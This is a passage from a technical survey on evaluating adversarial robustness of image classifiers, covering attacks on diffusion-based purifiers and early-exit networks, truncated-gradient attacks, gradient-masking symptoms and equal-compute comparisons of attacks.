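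The choice of attack matters even more on larger images. On ImageNet at 4/255, the heavier attack lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' untrained baseline from 46.92% to 35.31%, and ADDT's advantage shrank from 1.1 points to 0.5. Attacking 1,024 images took about seven days on eight graphics cards. Testing a purifier with few denoising steps takes much less computation. *ADBM* estimates that its attack on a five-step purifier takes about as much computation as a standard AutoAttack evaluation.

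The number of runs per PGD step is especially important when designers deliberately add randomness. Liu and colleagues added a random correction to DiffPure's denoising, which raised accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. They used ten random runs per PGD step in both tests. Since the correction makes the gradient noisier, ten runs give the attacker a less accurate average than they do without it, and part of the gain might vanish with more runs.

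In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) test a purifier that, at each denoising step, estimates the clean image, discards the remaining noise and adds entirely new noise at the next lower level. When the attack and the defense both used five denoising steps, robust accuracy rose steadily with the share of new noise. They interpret this as randomness making the purifier more robust. The same pattern would appear if the attacker's averaged gradient became less accurate, so the experiment would need to be repeated with more random runs.

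The random sampling used by Zhang and colleagues also makes a short surrogate riskier. With DDPM, smaller steps add less new noise, so short and long schedules approximate the same process. Random sampling replaces all the noise at every step, however small the step. In the independent-pattern model, starting from level 200, DDPM preserves about a third of a change to a strong pattern for any number of steps, while random sampling preserves about 6% after five steps and almost nothing after 100. Zhang and colleagues add guidance toward the input image to their final purifier, which can restore some of that influence, but a five-step surrogate could still be a very different function from a 100-step purifier. Their comparison of noise shares avoids this mismatch, although one of their clean-accuracy plots lists five attack steps and 100 defense steps.

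BPDA results are even harder to compare with full-gradient ones. BPDA usually substitutes the identity function for the purifier when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, so the substitute works fairly well for them, but it doesn't match diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes. Evaluations of new diffusion purifiers still use BPDA, including those in the 2025 paper on FreqPure and the 2026 paper on TARO. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA but 45.83% under the full gradient, so FreqPure's high accuracy under BPDA doesn't show that it is more robust than ADBM at 47.7%.

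## Attacking early exits and transferring to the deployed prediction

A diffusion purifier takes the same number of steps for every image, but an early-exit network stops at different points for different images. A perturbation can therefore change both the prediction at each exit and which exit the network uses. An attack that fools one exit may still fail if the network takes its prediction from another.

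### How the network chooses an exit

Let $h_k$ be the features after the $k$-th group of layers $F_k$, and let $g_k$ be the classifier at exit $k$. Then

$$h_k = F_k(h_{k-1}), \qquad h_0 = x, \qquad q_k = \operatorname{softmax}\big(g_k(h_k)\big),$$

where the softmax turns scores into class probabilities. With $N$ exits, the entropy rule of Hu and colleagues takes the prediction from exit

$$\tau(x) = \min\{k : H(q_k) < t_k\},$$

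or from exit $N$ if no exit passes the test. Here $H$ is the entropy and $t_k$ is the threshold at exit $k$. Their largest network has seven exits, six of which they added to ResNet-38, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the entropy can range from 0 to about 2.3, and the thresholds rise from 0.32 at exit 1 to 1.35 at exit 6. If exit 1 divides its probability between only two classes, it needs about 90% on one of them to stop the computation.

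*NEO-KD* (2023), which proposes a training method for multi-exit networks, uses the largest class probability instead of the entropy. It also tests an "anytime" setting, in which the exit depends only on a time limit, not on the image. In its review of earlier work, *Adaptive AI* (2026) lists other variants, with thresholds stored in a lookup table or computed from distances to class averages.

Attacking exit $k$ is forward truncation to the first $k$ groups of layers. The groups don't share weights, so the features may change size between groups, and there is no equivalent of a fixed point that later states approach. Transfer rates between exits are therefore weak evidence about the rates between iterates of one repeated block, where neighboring states can be nearly identical. The effect of an input-dependent stopping time does carry over, because it depends on the stopping rule and not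 on whether the layers share weights.

### Single, average and max-average attacks

Hu and colleagues define three attacks. Let $\ell_k(x')$ be the loss of exit $k$ on the true label, and let $x'$ range over all images within the budget:

$$x^{\text{single}}_k = \arg\max_{x'} \ell_k(x'), \qquad x^{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{x'} \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \ell_j(x'),$$

$$x^{\text{max-avg}} = x^{\text{single}}_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \ell_j\big(x^{\text{single}}_i\big).$$

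The single attack targets one exit. The average attack targets the mean loss of all exits. The max-average attack makes one image against each exit, then keeps the one with the highest mean loss.

If the search were perfect, the average attack would always reach a mean loss at least as high as the max-average attack, because it searches every image in the budget while the max-average attack chooses among only $N$ of them. But PGD is an imperfect search, and gradients from different exits may push a pixel's value in opposite directions. The same conflict arises in training, where the exits' losses compete during backpropagation (*Adaptive AI*).

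None of the formulas contains $\tau$ or the thresholds. An attacker who uses these formulas hopes that a high loss at one exit, or a high mean loss, will also cause a wrong prediction at the exit the network uses.

### Results on a seven-exit network

Hu and colleagues trained four versions of the seven-exit ResNet-38, one normally and three adversarially, each of the three on images from a different attack. They then attacked the four versions with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the deployed prediction in percent.

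| Attack at test time | Standard training | Trained against final exit | Trained against average attack | Trained against max-average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 83.74 | 82.42 | 83.79 |
| Exit 1 | 0.12 | 12.02 | 71.56 | 69.71 |
| Exit 2 | 0.01 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
| Exit 3 | 0.04 | 42.73 | 60.65 | 60.72 |
| Exit 4 | 0.06 | 34.95 | 50.17 | 47.82 |
| Exit 5 | 0.06 | 41.77 | 44.83 | 45.53 |
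| Exit 6 | 0.11 | 41.68 | 45.83 | 44.12 |
| Final exit | 0.13 | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| Average | 0.01 | 9.14 | 42.09 | 43.32 |
| Max-average | 0.01 | 7.15 | 40.53 | 43.43 |

With standard training, the choice of exit hardly matters because every attack reduces accuracy to almost zero, as it did for the equilibrium model without adversarial training.

The most misleading result is in the second column. An evaluator who attacked only the final exit would report 42.74% accuracy, slightly more than the 42.29% of an adversarially trained ResNet-38 without extra exits. Attacking exit 2 reduces accuracy to 5.58%. This network's early exits were never trained on images crafted to fool them, so an attacker can probably make exit 2 confident in a wrong answer, and the network then stops there. Hu and colleagues likewise explain that adversarial images leave through less-defended exits.

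When training covers all the exits, the pattern reverses. Attacks on exit 1 now leave about 70% accuracy, and attacks on the last three exits leave 44–50%. This is partly because images pass through more of the network before exiting. The network trained against the max-average attack used an average of 57.81 million operations per image, compared with 29.41 million for the normally trained one and 79.42 million for the full ResNet-38. The final exit is still not the best target on the network trained against the max-average attack. Attacking exit 6 leaves accuracy 5.7 points lower than attacking the final exit does, and the average attack leaves it 6.5 points lower.

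Their three-exit networks show the same weakness when trained only against attacks on the final exit. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy was 96.70% under the final-exit attack and 60.50% under the exit-1 attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a version of the compact network MobileNetV2 had 46.69% accuracy under the final-exit attack, 37.40% under the exit-1 attack and 35.20% under the average attack.

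Hu and colleagues report the lowest figure in each column as the "worst case". For the network trained against the max-average attack, this is 43.32%, about one point above the plain ResNet-38, which they count as a gain in robustness. But like CNN-F's "Min" column, it is the lowest of several averages. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the most successful attack on each image instead. The reported gain would disappear if combining the nine attacks this way lowered accuracy by only a little over one point.

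### Why images transfer between exits

The exits of one network share layers, which ties their gradients together. For a later exit $j > i$, both gradients pass through the features $h_i$:

$$\nabla_x \ell_i = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{dx}, \qquad \nabla_x \ell_j = \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{dx}.$$

The second factor is the same in both. Whether an image made against exit $i$ also harms exit $j$ depends, to first order, on whether moving the shared features in the same direction raises both losses. Nearby exits have few layers between them that could change that direction. Training two exits to give the same predictions should also align them.

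*NEO-KD* measures transfer between exits on a seven-exit network for CIFAR-100. The researchers took test images that every exit classified correctly, attacked one exit at a time with 50 PGD steps at 8/255, and recorded how often each exit failed. With adversarial training alone, images made against exit 1 fooled exit 1 in 82% of cases, exit 2 in 29% and exit 7 in 13%. Images made against exit 7 fooled exit 7 in 80% of cases, exit 6 in 36% and exit 1 in 16%. An attacker who didn't know which exit would supply the prediction would do best to attack the middle of the network. Images made against exit 4 fooled the other exits 28% of the time on average, compared with 18% for images made against exit 1 and 20% for exit 7.

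Adversarial training may account for some of this poor transfer. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred less between two separate networks when both had trained on PGD images. The difference between the standard and adversarially trained columns for Hu and colleagues' ResNet-38 fits that finding.

Training exits to agree increases transfer. In self-distillation, a common way to improve early exits, each exit learns to copy the last exit's predictions. The next table compares self-distillation with other training methods. Its values are percentages averaged over the seven exits.

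| Training method | Success on attacked exit | Success on other exits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 77.2 | 23.7 | 0.31 |
| With self-distillation from last exit | 74.6 | 33.4 | 0.45 |
| With neighbor distillation | 65.1 | 22.8 | 0.35 |
| With both parts of NEO-KD | 60.8 | 20.1 | 0.33 |

Under self-distillation, an image made against exit 6 fooled exit 7 in 63% of cases, up from 42%.

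### How NEO-KD tries to reduce transfer

NEO-KD adds two terms to adversarial training. The first, neighbor distillation, trains each exit's prediction on an adversarial image to match an average of that exit's and its neighbors' predictions on the clean image, so different exits learn from different averages.

The second term divides the wrong classes among the exits. For each training image, an exit keeps its probabilities for the true class and its share of the wrong classes, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With 100 classes and seven exits, each exit gets 14 wrong classes, and the assignment changes at random every epoch (one pass through the training data). If one exit leans toward "wolf" when its confidence is low and another leans toward "truck", a perturbation that pushes the first toward "wolf" should affect the second less.

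The method made the exits more robust to the paper's attacks. On CIFAR-10 with three exits, mean accuracy over the exits rose from 40.04% to 44.20% under the average attack and from 45.91% to 48.30% under the max-average attack. On CIFAR-100 with seven exits, mean accuracy rose from 18.05% to 22.82% under an average attack with 100 PGD steps.

The ratios in the last table suggest a different explanation from the paper's. Under NEO-KD, images fool the attacked exit and the other exits less often, by similar proportions. Relative to success on the target, transfer is no lower than with adversarial training alone. NEO-KD seems to have made each exit harder to fool but, except in comparison with self-distillation, left the dependence between exits about the same. A CIFAR-10 ablation is consistent with this, since dividing the wrong classes without neighbor distillation gave 39.01%, slightly worse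 than using neither.

The paper's tests with supposedly stronger attacks also used a success criterion that doesn't match the deployed rule. On the seven-exit network without distillation, accuracy was 36.49% under CW and 37.98% under AutoAttack, about twice the 18.05% under PGD. Both adapted attacks counted an image as adversarial only if it fooled all seven exits. A deployed network uses one exit, or sometimes a combination of several, so an image that fools six can be very useful to an attacker. If the adapted AutoAttack still returned the original image after a failure, it would have discarded such images, the same flaw that spoiled SODEF's transfer test. For NEO-KD itself, the CW results are identical to the AutoAttack results at every exit, which looks like a copying error.

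*NEO-KD* reports that images made against later exits raise the total loss more than images made against earlier ones, so the average and max-average attacks are biased toward the later exits. The scale of the losses then determines which exits the attack damages most, regardless of how likely the network is to use them.

### Fooling every early exit but not the last

Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, built an attack that separates the early exits from the final one on purpose. Their "Early Attack" looks for an image on which every early exit changes its label and the final exit does not. If $p$ is the final exit's original label, $q_{k,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at exit $k$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the attack minimizes

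$$\|\delta\| + c_0\Big(\sum_k q_{k,p} \;-\; \alpha\sum_{j\ne p}\max(q_{N,p}-q_{N,j},\,0)\Big).$$

The first sum lowers the probability of $p$ at the exits, and the second keeps $p$ ahead of the other classes at the last exit. The constants $c_0$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between the two sums. The next table gives the percentage of images on which the attack met both conditions.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
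|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35 | 86 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 97 |
| ResNet-56 | 81 | 96 |

An attacker can fool every intermediate output and leave the last one unchanged, often on nearly every image. Ordinary PGD and single-step attacks succeeded at this only 0% to 2% of the time. Haque and Yang attribute these low rates to a loss that ignores the final exit. Fooling the early exits therefore doesn't guarantee fooling the last one, though an ordinary attack on them may well transfer more often. The perturbations were penalized for their size instead of held to a fixed limit, so the percentages aren't comparable with results at 8/255.

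On CIFAR-10, the attack usually failed to fool MobileNet's last early exit, which kept the correct label along with the final exit. Only two layers separate these exits, and Haque and Yang conclude that exits so close together are hard to fool separately. ResNet-56's exits are further apart, and the attack had less trouble fooling them separately. This matches the stronger transfer between neighboring exits in *NEO-KD*.

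Studies of intermediate layers disagree on how well attacks transfer from later layers to earlier ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attached a linear classifier to each layer of an already trained ResNet152 and attacked the layers one at a time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero, but attacks on early, middle and late layers mostly affected only their own part of the network. Haque and Yang found that when they attacked the final output directly, more than 77% of the adversarial images had a changed label from the first exit onward. The results may differ because exits trained together with the network shape the features they share, while classifiers added to a frozen network can't change the features they read. The networks and attacks also differ, so this is only a guess.

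Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defense on the finding that attacks transfer poorly between layers. It combines many layers' predictions on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, using a method called CrossMax that prevents any single layer from dominating. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores, and takes the third-highest value for each class.

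Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the CrossMax readout masked gradients. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy and 500 steps of PGD on the deployed output left 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defense, where accuracy fell to 32.6%. Adding EOT, more steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

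Even when attacking one layer doesn't make the others fail with it, attacking all the layers together can. An averaged objective also worked better here than the deployed one, because the deployed readout used all the layers and the average only smoothed out its many jumps. An exit rule uses only one output at a time, so an average over all outputs can be a poor substitute for it.

### An invented three-exit example

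Suppose that a network has three exits and chooses between "cat" and "dog". It stops at exit 1 or 2 if the larger probability is at least 0.80, and otherwise continues to exit 3. The image shows a cat. Exit 1 gives the clean image a 0.90 probability of "cat", so the network stops there with the right label. The attacker has three perturbed images to choose from, all within the budget:

| Image | "Cat" at exit 1 | "Cat" at exit 2 | "Cat" at exit 3 | Mean loss | Deployed prediction |
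|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.57 | Cat, from exit 3 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.92 | Dog, from exit 2 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.83 | Cat, from exit 1 |

The loss at each exit is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "cat".

A single attack on exit 1 selects image A, which makes exit 1 predict "dog". But exit 1 gives "dog" a probability of only 0.65, too low for the classifier to stop there. Exit 2's confidence is also too low, and exit 3 classifies the image correctly. The attack fools exit 1 but doesn't change the deployed prediction, because it also lowers exit 1's confidence.

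Single attacks on exits 2 and 3 both select image C, as do the average and max-average attacks. Exits 2 and 3 are badly wrong about C, but the network never runs them because exit 1 classifies C correctly with high confidence. No attack in this example selects image B, the only one that fools the network. B has a lower mean loss than C, but exit 1 has low confidence on it, so the network continues to exit 2, which misclassifies it with high confidence.

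### What the attack has to optimize

The deployed loss is $\ell_{\tau(x')}(x')$, the loss at the exit that the perturbed image reaches. This loss can jump when the image changes exits, and backpropagation misses these jumps, as it does with CNN-F's switching activations. It returns only the gradient of the current exit's loss, which doesn't show that slightly lowering the confidence at exit 1 would send the image on to an exit that is easier to fool.

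One remedy is to search exit by exit. For each $k$, the attacker raises $\ell_k$ while penalizing any earlier exit confident enough to stop the network, and penalizing exit $k$ itself if it isn't confident enough:

$$\max_{x'}\; \ell_k(x') - \lambda\sum_{j<k}\max\big(0,\,t_j-H(q_j)\big) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,H(q_k)-t_k\big).$$

The last penalty disappears when $k = N$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. In the invented example, with top probability in place of entropy, the search for $k = 2$ would favor image B if $\lambda$ were large enough. An attacker runs all $N$ searches and counts the image as broken if the deployed network misclassifies any of the results.

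The alternative is a single search with a smooth version of the rule. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a training method that puts a soft gate at each exit, which gives part of the weight to that exit and the rest to the next. An attacker could do the same. Let $s_k$ be a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly as the entropy falls below $t_k$, with $s_N = 1$, and let $\pi_k = s_k\prod_{j<k}(1-s_j)$. The attacker then maximizes $\sum_k \pi_k\ell_k$, whose gradient is

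$$\sum_k \pi_k\nabla\ell_k + \sum_k \ell_k\nabla\pi_k .$$

The first sum raises the loss at the exits, and the second changes which exit the image takes. The average attack corresponds to fixing every $\pi_k$ at $1/N$, which removes the second sum. With smoothed gates, a huge loss at an exit the image is unlikely to reach can still dominate the total. The attacker should therefore sharpen the gates as the search proceeds and check each image under the real exit rule. Neither Hu and colleagues nor *NEO-KD* describes an attack that includes the exit rule in either way, so the robustness they report may be too high.

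The attack objective depends on the exit rule. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes a patience rule, which stops once enough consecutive exits agree. An attacker would need that many consecutive exits to agree on the same wrong class, because fooling one exit would usually just reset the count. Some recent attacks change the route for purposes other than misclassification. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers attacks that increase computation, such as DeepSloth and DDAS, and *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) covers manipulating the route to leak private inputs.

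The same formulas apply to a loop that stops when its state has settled, with the size of the last change replacing the entropy. If the loop applies the same readout to every iterate and its states change slowly near the end, the attacker may need to cover only a few of the possible stopping times. However, a perturbation that makes the loop settle much earlier or later can still make it predict from a state that the attack did not cover.

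## Checking whether a truncated attack has understated vulnerability

Robust accuracy under a truncated attack is only an upper bound on the true value, and the figure alone doesn't show how large the gap is. An evaluator has to vary the attack in several ways and see how the accuracy changes.

### Nine defenses that looked stronger than they were

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-examined nine classifiers that adjust the image or the network at test time. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. "Plain" is the same classifier without the defense. APGD is PGD with an automatically chosen step size.

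| Defense | What it does before answering | Original | New | Plain | Attack behind the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves a neural ODE | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | APGD on the plain classifier, transferred |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the network's activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | APGD with BPDA |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the summed loss of all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | Transfer, plus APGD with BPDA and EOT on a shortened loop |
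| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the current prediction | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | RayS, which sees only predicted labels |
| SOAP | Makes predictions on altered copies agree | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | APGD with gradients averaged over intermediate images |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step toward what a second network rates as clean | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | APGD through the full defense |
| AID-Purifier | Takes several such steps | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | APGD with BPDA |
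| Contrastive purifier | Restores the image's usual similarity to altered copies | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| ADP | Denoises the image | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | APGD with exact gradients and EOT |

The designers of closed-loop control had claimed about 50%, and the 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original attack.

Five of the defenses used a plain classifier that was already robust. In the new tests, four of them were less robust than their plain classifier alone, and the fifth was no better. ADP, which was not one of these five, kept a real advantage over its plain classifier, but only about half of what its designers had reported.

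No single attack would have exposed all nine defenses. SODEF's claimed gain disappeared against images made without its loop, ADP's against an attack that used exact gradients through its loop, and the anti-adversary defense's against an attack that used no gradients. SOAP's original evaluation used images made with a single gradient step on the plain classifier. The new attack ran for 1,000 steps and averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, to push each of them toward a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 3.7%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the averaging.

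### The procedure

An evaluator who starts with a truncated attack can test it in six steps:

1. Tabulate robust accuracy by the number of iterations attacked and the number deployed.
2. Raise the attacked number $k$ until accuracy stops falling.
3. On a few images, compare the truncated gradient with the full one.
4. Start a full-loop attack from the truncated attack's images.
5. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
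6. Enlarge the perturbation budget until accuracy has to reach zero.

The evaluator should save the images from every attack, including the unsuccessful ones, and record which test images survive.

### Varying the iteration counts

Each row of the table is a deployed loop length, and each column is an attack through $k$ iterations. Forward and backward truncation need separate tables. Every cell should use the same test images, budget and number of PGD steps.

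With forward truncation, recording how often the images fool the shortened loop also helps. If they fool it but not the deployed loop, the search worked and the images transferred poorly. If they fool neither, the gradient may be bad or the search too short. If accuracy is lowest at some $k$ below $T$, as in some of the tests with repeated diffusion purification, attacking through more iterations may give a noisier or less useful gradient.

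The tests of Hedge Defense fill part of one row. The deployed defense takes 20 steps. Croce and colleagues attacked it on three classifiers, including either none or five of those steps in the attack. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Plain classifier | Attack at $k=0$ | Attack at $k=5$ | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

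At $k=0$, the defense seems to add 3 to 9 points of accuracy. At $k=5$, the gain almost disappears on two classifiers and becomes a loss on the third. The attack at $k=5$ also averaged over four random runs, so the extra iterations may not explain the whole change. There are no results for $k=10$ or $k=20$, where the attack might have lowered accuracy further.

If accuracy under attack falls steadily as $k$ rises, the shorter attacks understated the vulnerability. A plateau is harder to interpret. Backward truncation fails at every $k$ below $T$ in a loop without input injection, and up to $k=7$ in the two-rate loop. An evaluator who tried one, three and five iterations on either loop would see three failed attacks and might conclude that $k$ didn't matter. A plateau can also mean that all the attacks share a defect unrelated to $k$, such as too small a step size.

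A plateau in accuracy as PGD steps increase can mislead in the same way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-attacked thirteen published defenses and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although their designers had already tested almost all of them with attacks tailored to the defense. One defense, a group of networks trained to make different mistakes, had a reported accuracy of 48% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tripling PGD's step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. More steps didn't lower it further, but restarting the search three times gave 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the classifier gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary toward the original, gave 5%, and 0% after a few repetitions.

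A plateau is better evidence when other changes to the attack also fail to lower accuracy much. On another of the thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, then tried 200 PGD steps and ten restarts, which lowered it by only one more point. They thought a much lower figure was unlikely, partly because both the defense and the attack were simple, but still described the result as empirical.

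### Combining attacks image by image

Average accuracy can stay flat while the attacks break different images. Suppose an evaluator runs attack A, with $k=5$, and attack B, with $k=10$, on the same 1,000 test images. The classifier still labels 489 images correctly after attack A and 494 after attack B, which looks like a plateau at about 49%.

However, only 410 images survive both attacks. Attack A breaks 84 images that survive B, and B breaks 79 that survive A. An attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works, so robust accuracy is at most 41.0%, not 48.9%, the lower of the two attacks' separate averages.

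The evaluator should therefore count an image as robust only if it survives every attack at every $k$. On Hedge Defense, this gave an accuracy at most 0.6 points below that under the better attack alone, so the two attacks broke mostly the same images. An evaluator can't judge this overlap from the averages alone.

For a randomized classifier, the evaluator should use many runs to choose among candidate images, as Liu and colleagues do in their correction to AutoAttack, and then score the chosen image on new random draws.

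### Comparing the gradients

The full gradient may be too expensive for a complete attack but affordable on 20 images, with checkpointing if memory is short. Let $g$ be the full gradient and $g_k$ the truncated one. Two standard measures are the share of pixels on which their signs agree and the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g, g_k) = \frac{g\cdot g_k}{\|g\|\,\|g_k\|},$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. For an attack with sign steps, a weighted sign agreement is more informative:

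$$S = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k,i})}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

$S$ is the increase in the deployed loss from a small truncated-gradient step, divided by the increase from a full-gradient step. If $S$ is negative, the truncated step lowers the loss.

The measures can disagree. In the earlier example with 21 pixels, the full gradient is 10 at one pixel and 1 at each of the others, and truncation turns each 1 into −0.1. The cosine is high, at 0.89, but only one of the 21 signs is right and $S$ is −0.33. If truncation instead reduced the 10 to 0.1 and left the other values unchanged, the cosine would be only 0.43, but every sign would be right and $S$ would be 1.

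The evaluator should measure how closely the truncated and full gradients agree on partly attacked images as well as clean ones, since the loop may behave differently on partly attacked images. If the defense is randomized, both gradients should use the same random draws. Comparing two full gradients from different draws shows how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

Low agreement suggests that truncation is weakening the attack. High agreement rules out truncation as the problem but doesn't show that the full gradient is useful for the attack. A simple check is to take a small step along the sign of $g$ and see whether the deployed loss rises by about as much as $g$ predicts.

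Even a correct gradient may be a useful guide over only a small part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps whenever a tiny change in the image alters which activations are largest. The gradient is accurate between jumps but is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the budget. For each step, they averaged gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and they reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

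### Continuing with the full loop

Next, the evaluator uses the truncated attack's images as starting points for a full-loop attack. The budget must still be centered on the original image, or the second attack could add another 8/255 to the first attack's changes. The attack should keep the image with the highest deployed loss it has found, so that a bad step can't undo earlier progress.

If accuracy falls from 49% to 40%, the truncated attack missed adversarial images for at least 9% of the test set. If accuracy doesn't change, the images from the truncated attack may already be close to a local maximum of the deployed loss, or the full gradient may be useless. The small-step check helps distinguish these cases. Also running the full-loop attack from random starting points guards against missing a better maximum elsewhere in the budget.

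Attack images that don't yet cause an error are useful starting points because many have a high loss. AutoAttack discards them, which spoiled SODEF's transfer test. On Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy when AutoAttack returned only successful images and 65.9% when it returned the highest-loss image found.

### Attacks without gradients and larger budgets

A gradient-free attack that breaks images the other attacks missed is strong evidence that the gradient attacks were failing. A weaker result doesn't show that they were working, because gradient-free attacks work poorly on large images and on classifiers that use randomness.

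The type of gradient-free attack matters too. The anti-adversary defense makes the classifier very confident almost everywhere, so score-based attacks such as Square have few useful score differences to follow. RayS needs only the predicted label, and with 10,000 queries it reduced the defended and plain classifiers to the same 66.6% accuracy. The defense's designers had also tried label-only attacks, but these left both classifiers at 86.0% accuracy, compared with 88.0% on clean images. An attack that barely affects the plain classifier is probably misconfigured or too short, so it is worth testing attacks on that classifier first.

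Enlarging the budget can test the attack, because the limits on true robust accuracy at large budgets are known in advance. If the attacker may change every color value by the full range, they can replace the image with one that the classifier assigns to another class, so accuracy must be zero. Half the range is enough to turn every image the same gray. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy then can't exceed 10%, because the classifier can give the gray image only one label. One defense examined by Tramèr and colleagues had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. Its designers took the decline in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, although true robust accuracy could not have been that high. A better attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, from the reported 57% to under 5%.

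The table lists several results that should make an evaluator suspect gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues listed most of them, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds the comparison with attacks transferred from a similar network.

| Symptom | Why it points to a failing attack |
|---|---|
| One gradient step beats many | A longer search should improve on a single step |
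| A gradient-free or transfer attack beats the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could run that attack too |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | It includes every image in the smaller budget |
| An unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified | The attacker could replace the whole image |

CNN-F showed the transfer symptom, since the attack on its first pass was more effective than the end-to-end attack. Attack failure was even plainer for the equilibrium model that was more accurate under attack than on clean images.

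*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a very large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger attacks as another symptom. Such a gap suggests that the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction. Two published defenses showed this gap, and one of them also kept some accuracy under an unlimited budget.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports accuracy of 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. Transferred images left accuracy at 59.17%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. One PGD step left it at 76.31%, compared with 43.65% after 20 steps. The gap is large, but a single ordinary PGD step isn't a fair single-step attack because it uses only part of the budget.

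The paper concludes from these checks that its method doesn't obfuscate gradients. That may be right, but passing the checks doesn't prove that an accuracy figure is correct. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defenses with overestimated robustness that showed no clear symptom. One part of the attacker's loss dominated the gradient and led the search in a poor direction without blocking it.

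### Comparing attacks at equal compute

Truncation reduces the computation needed for each attack step, so the attacker can run more steps with the same compute. Comparing a truncated attack with a full one at 100 steps each therefore understates the benefit of truncation.

As an example, let $T=40$, and suppose a backward iteration takes twice as much compute as a forward one. The attacker has 12,000 units of compute for each image, where one unit is the compute used by one forward iteration.

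| Attack | Forward cost | Backward cost | Cost per step | Steps for 12,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 40 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| Backward truncation, $k=5$ | 40 | 10 | 50 | 240 |
| Forward truncation, $k=5$ | 5 | 10 | 15 | 800 |

If 100 full-gradient steps break more images than 800 forward-truncated ones, the extra steps haven't made up for the mismatch in the objective. If the truncated attack breaks more, it is the better use of this budget, but the full-gradient attack might do better with a larger one. Plotting accuracy against compute shows whether either attack is still improving.

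The saving from truncation matters most for randomized defenses. With 20 random runs per step, 12,000 units allow 40 steps with forward truncation and 12 with backward truncation, but only five with the full gradient, which leaves little time to correct an early mistake.

Some of the compute is easy to overlook. Checkpointing the full gradient adds roughly one more forward pass, which raises a step to 160 units and leaves enough compute for 75 steps. Forward truncation never computes the deployed output, so each test of an image on the real loop takes 40 extra units. Testing after every 20 steps reduces the 800 steps to about 705. Equal compute is also a poor basis for judging gradient-free attacks as a diagnostic, because RayS's 10,000 queries would take 400,000 units here, 33 times the whole budget.

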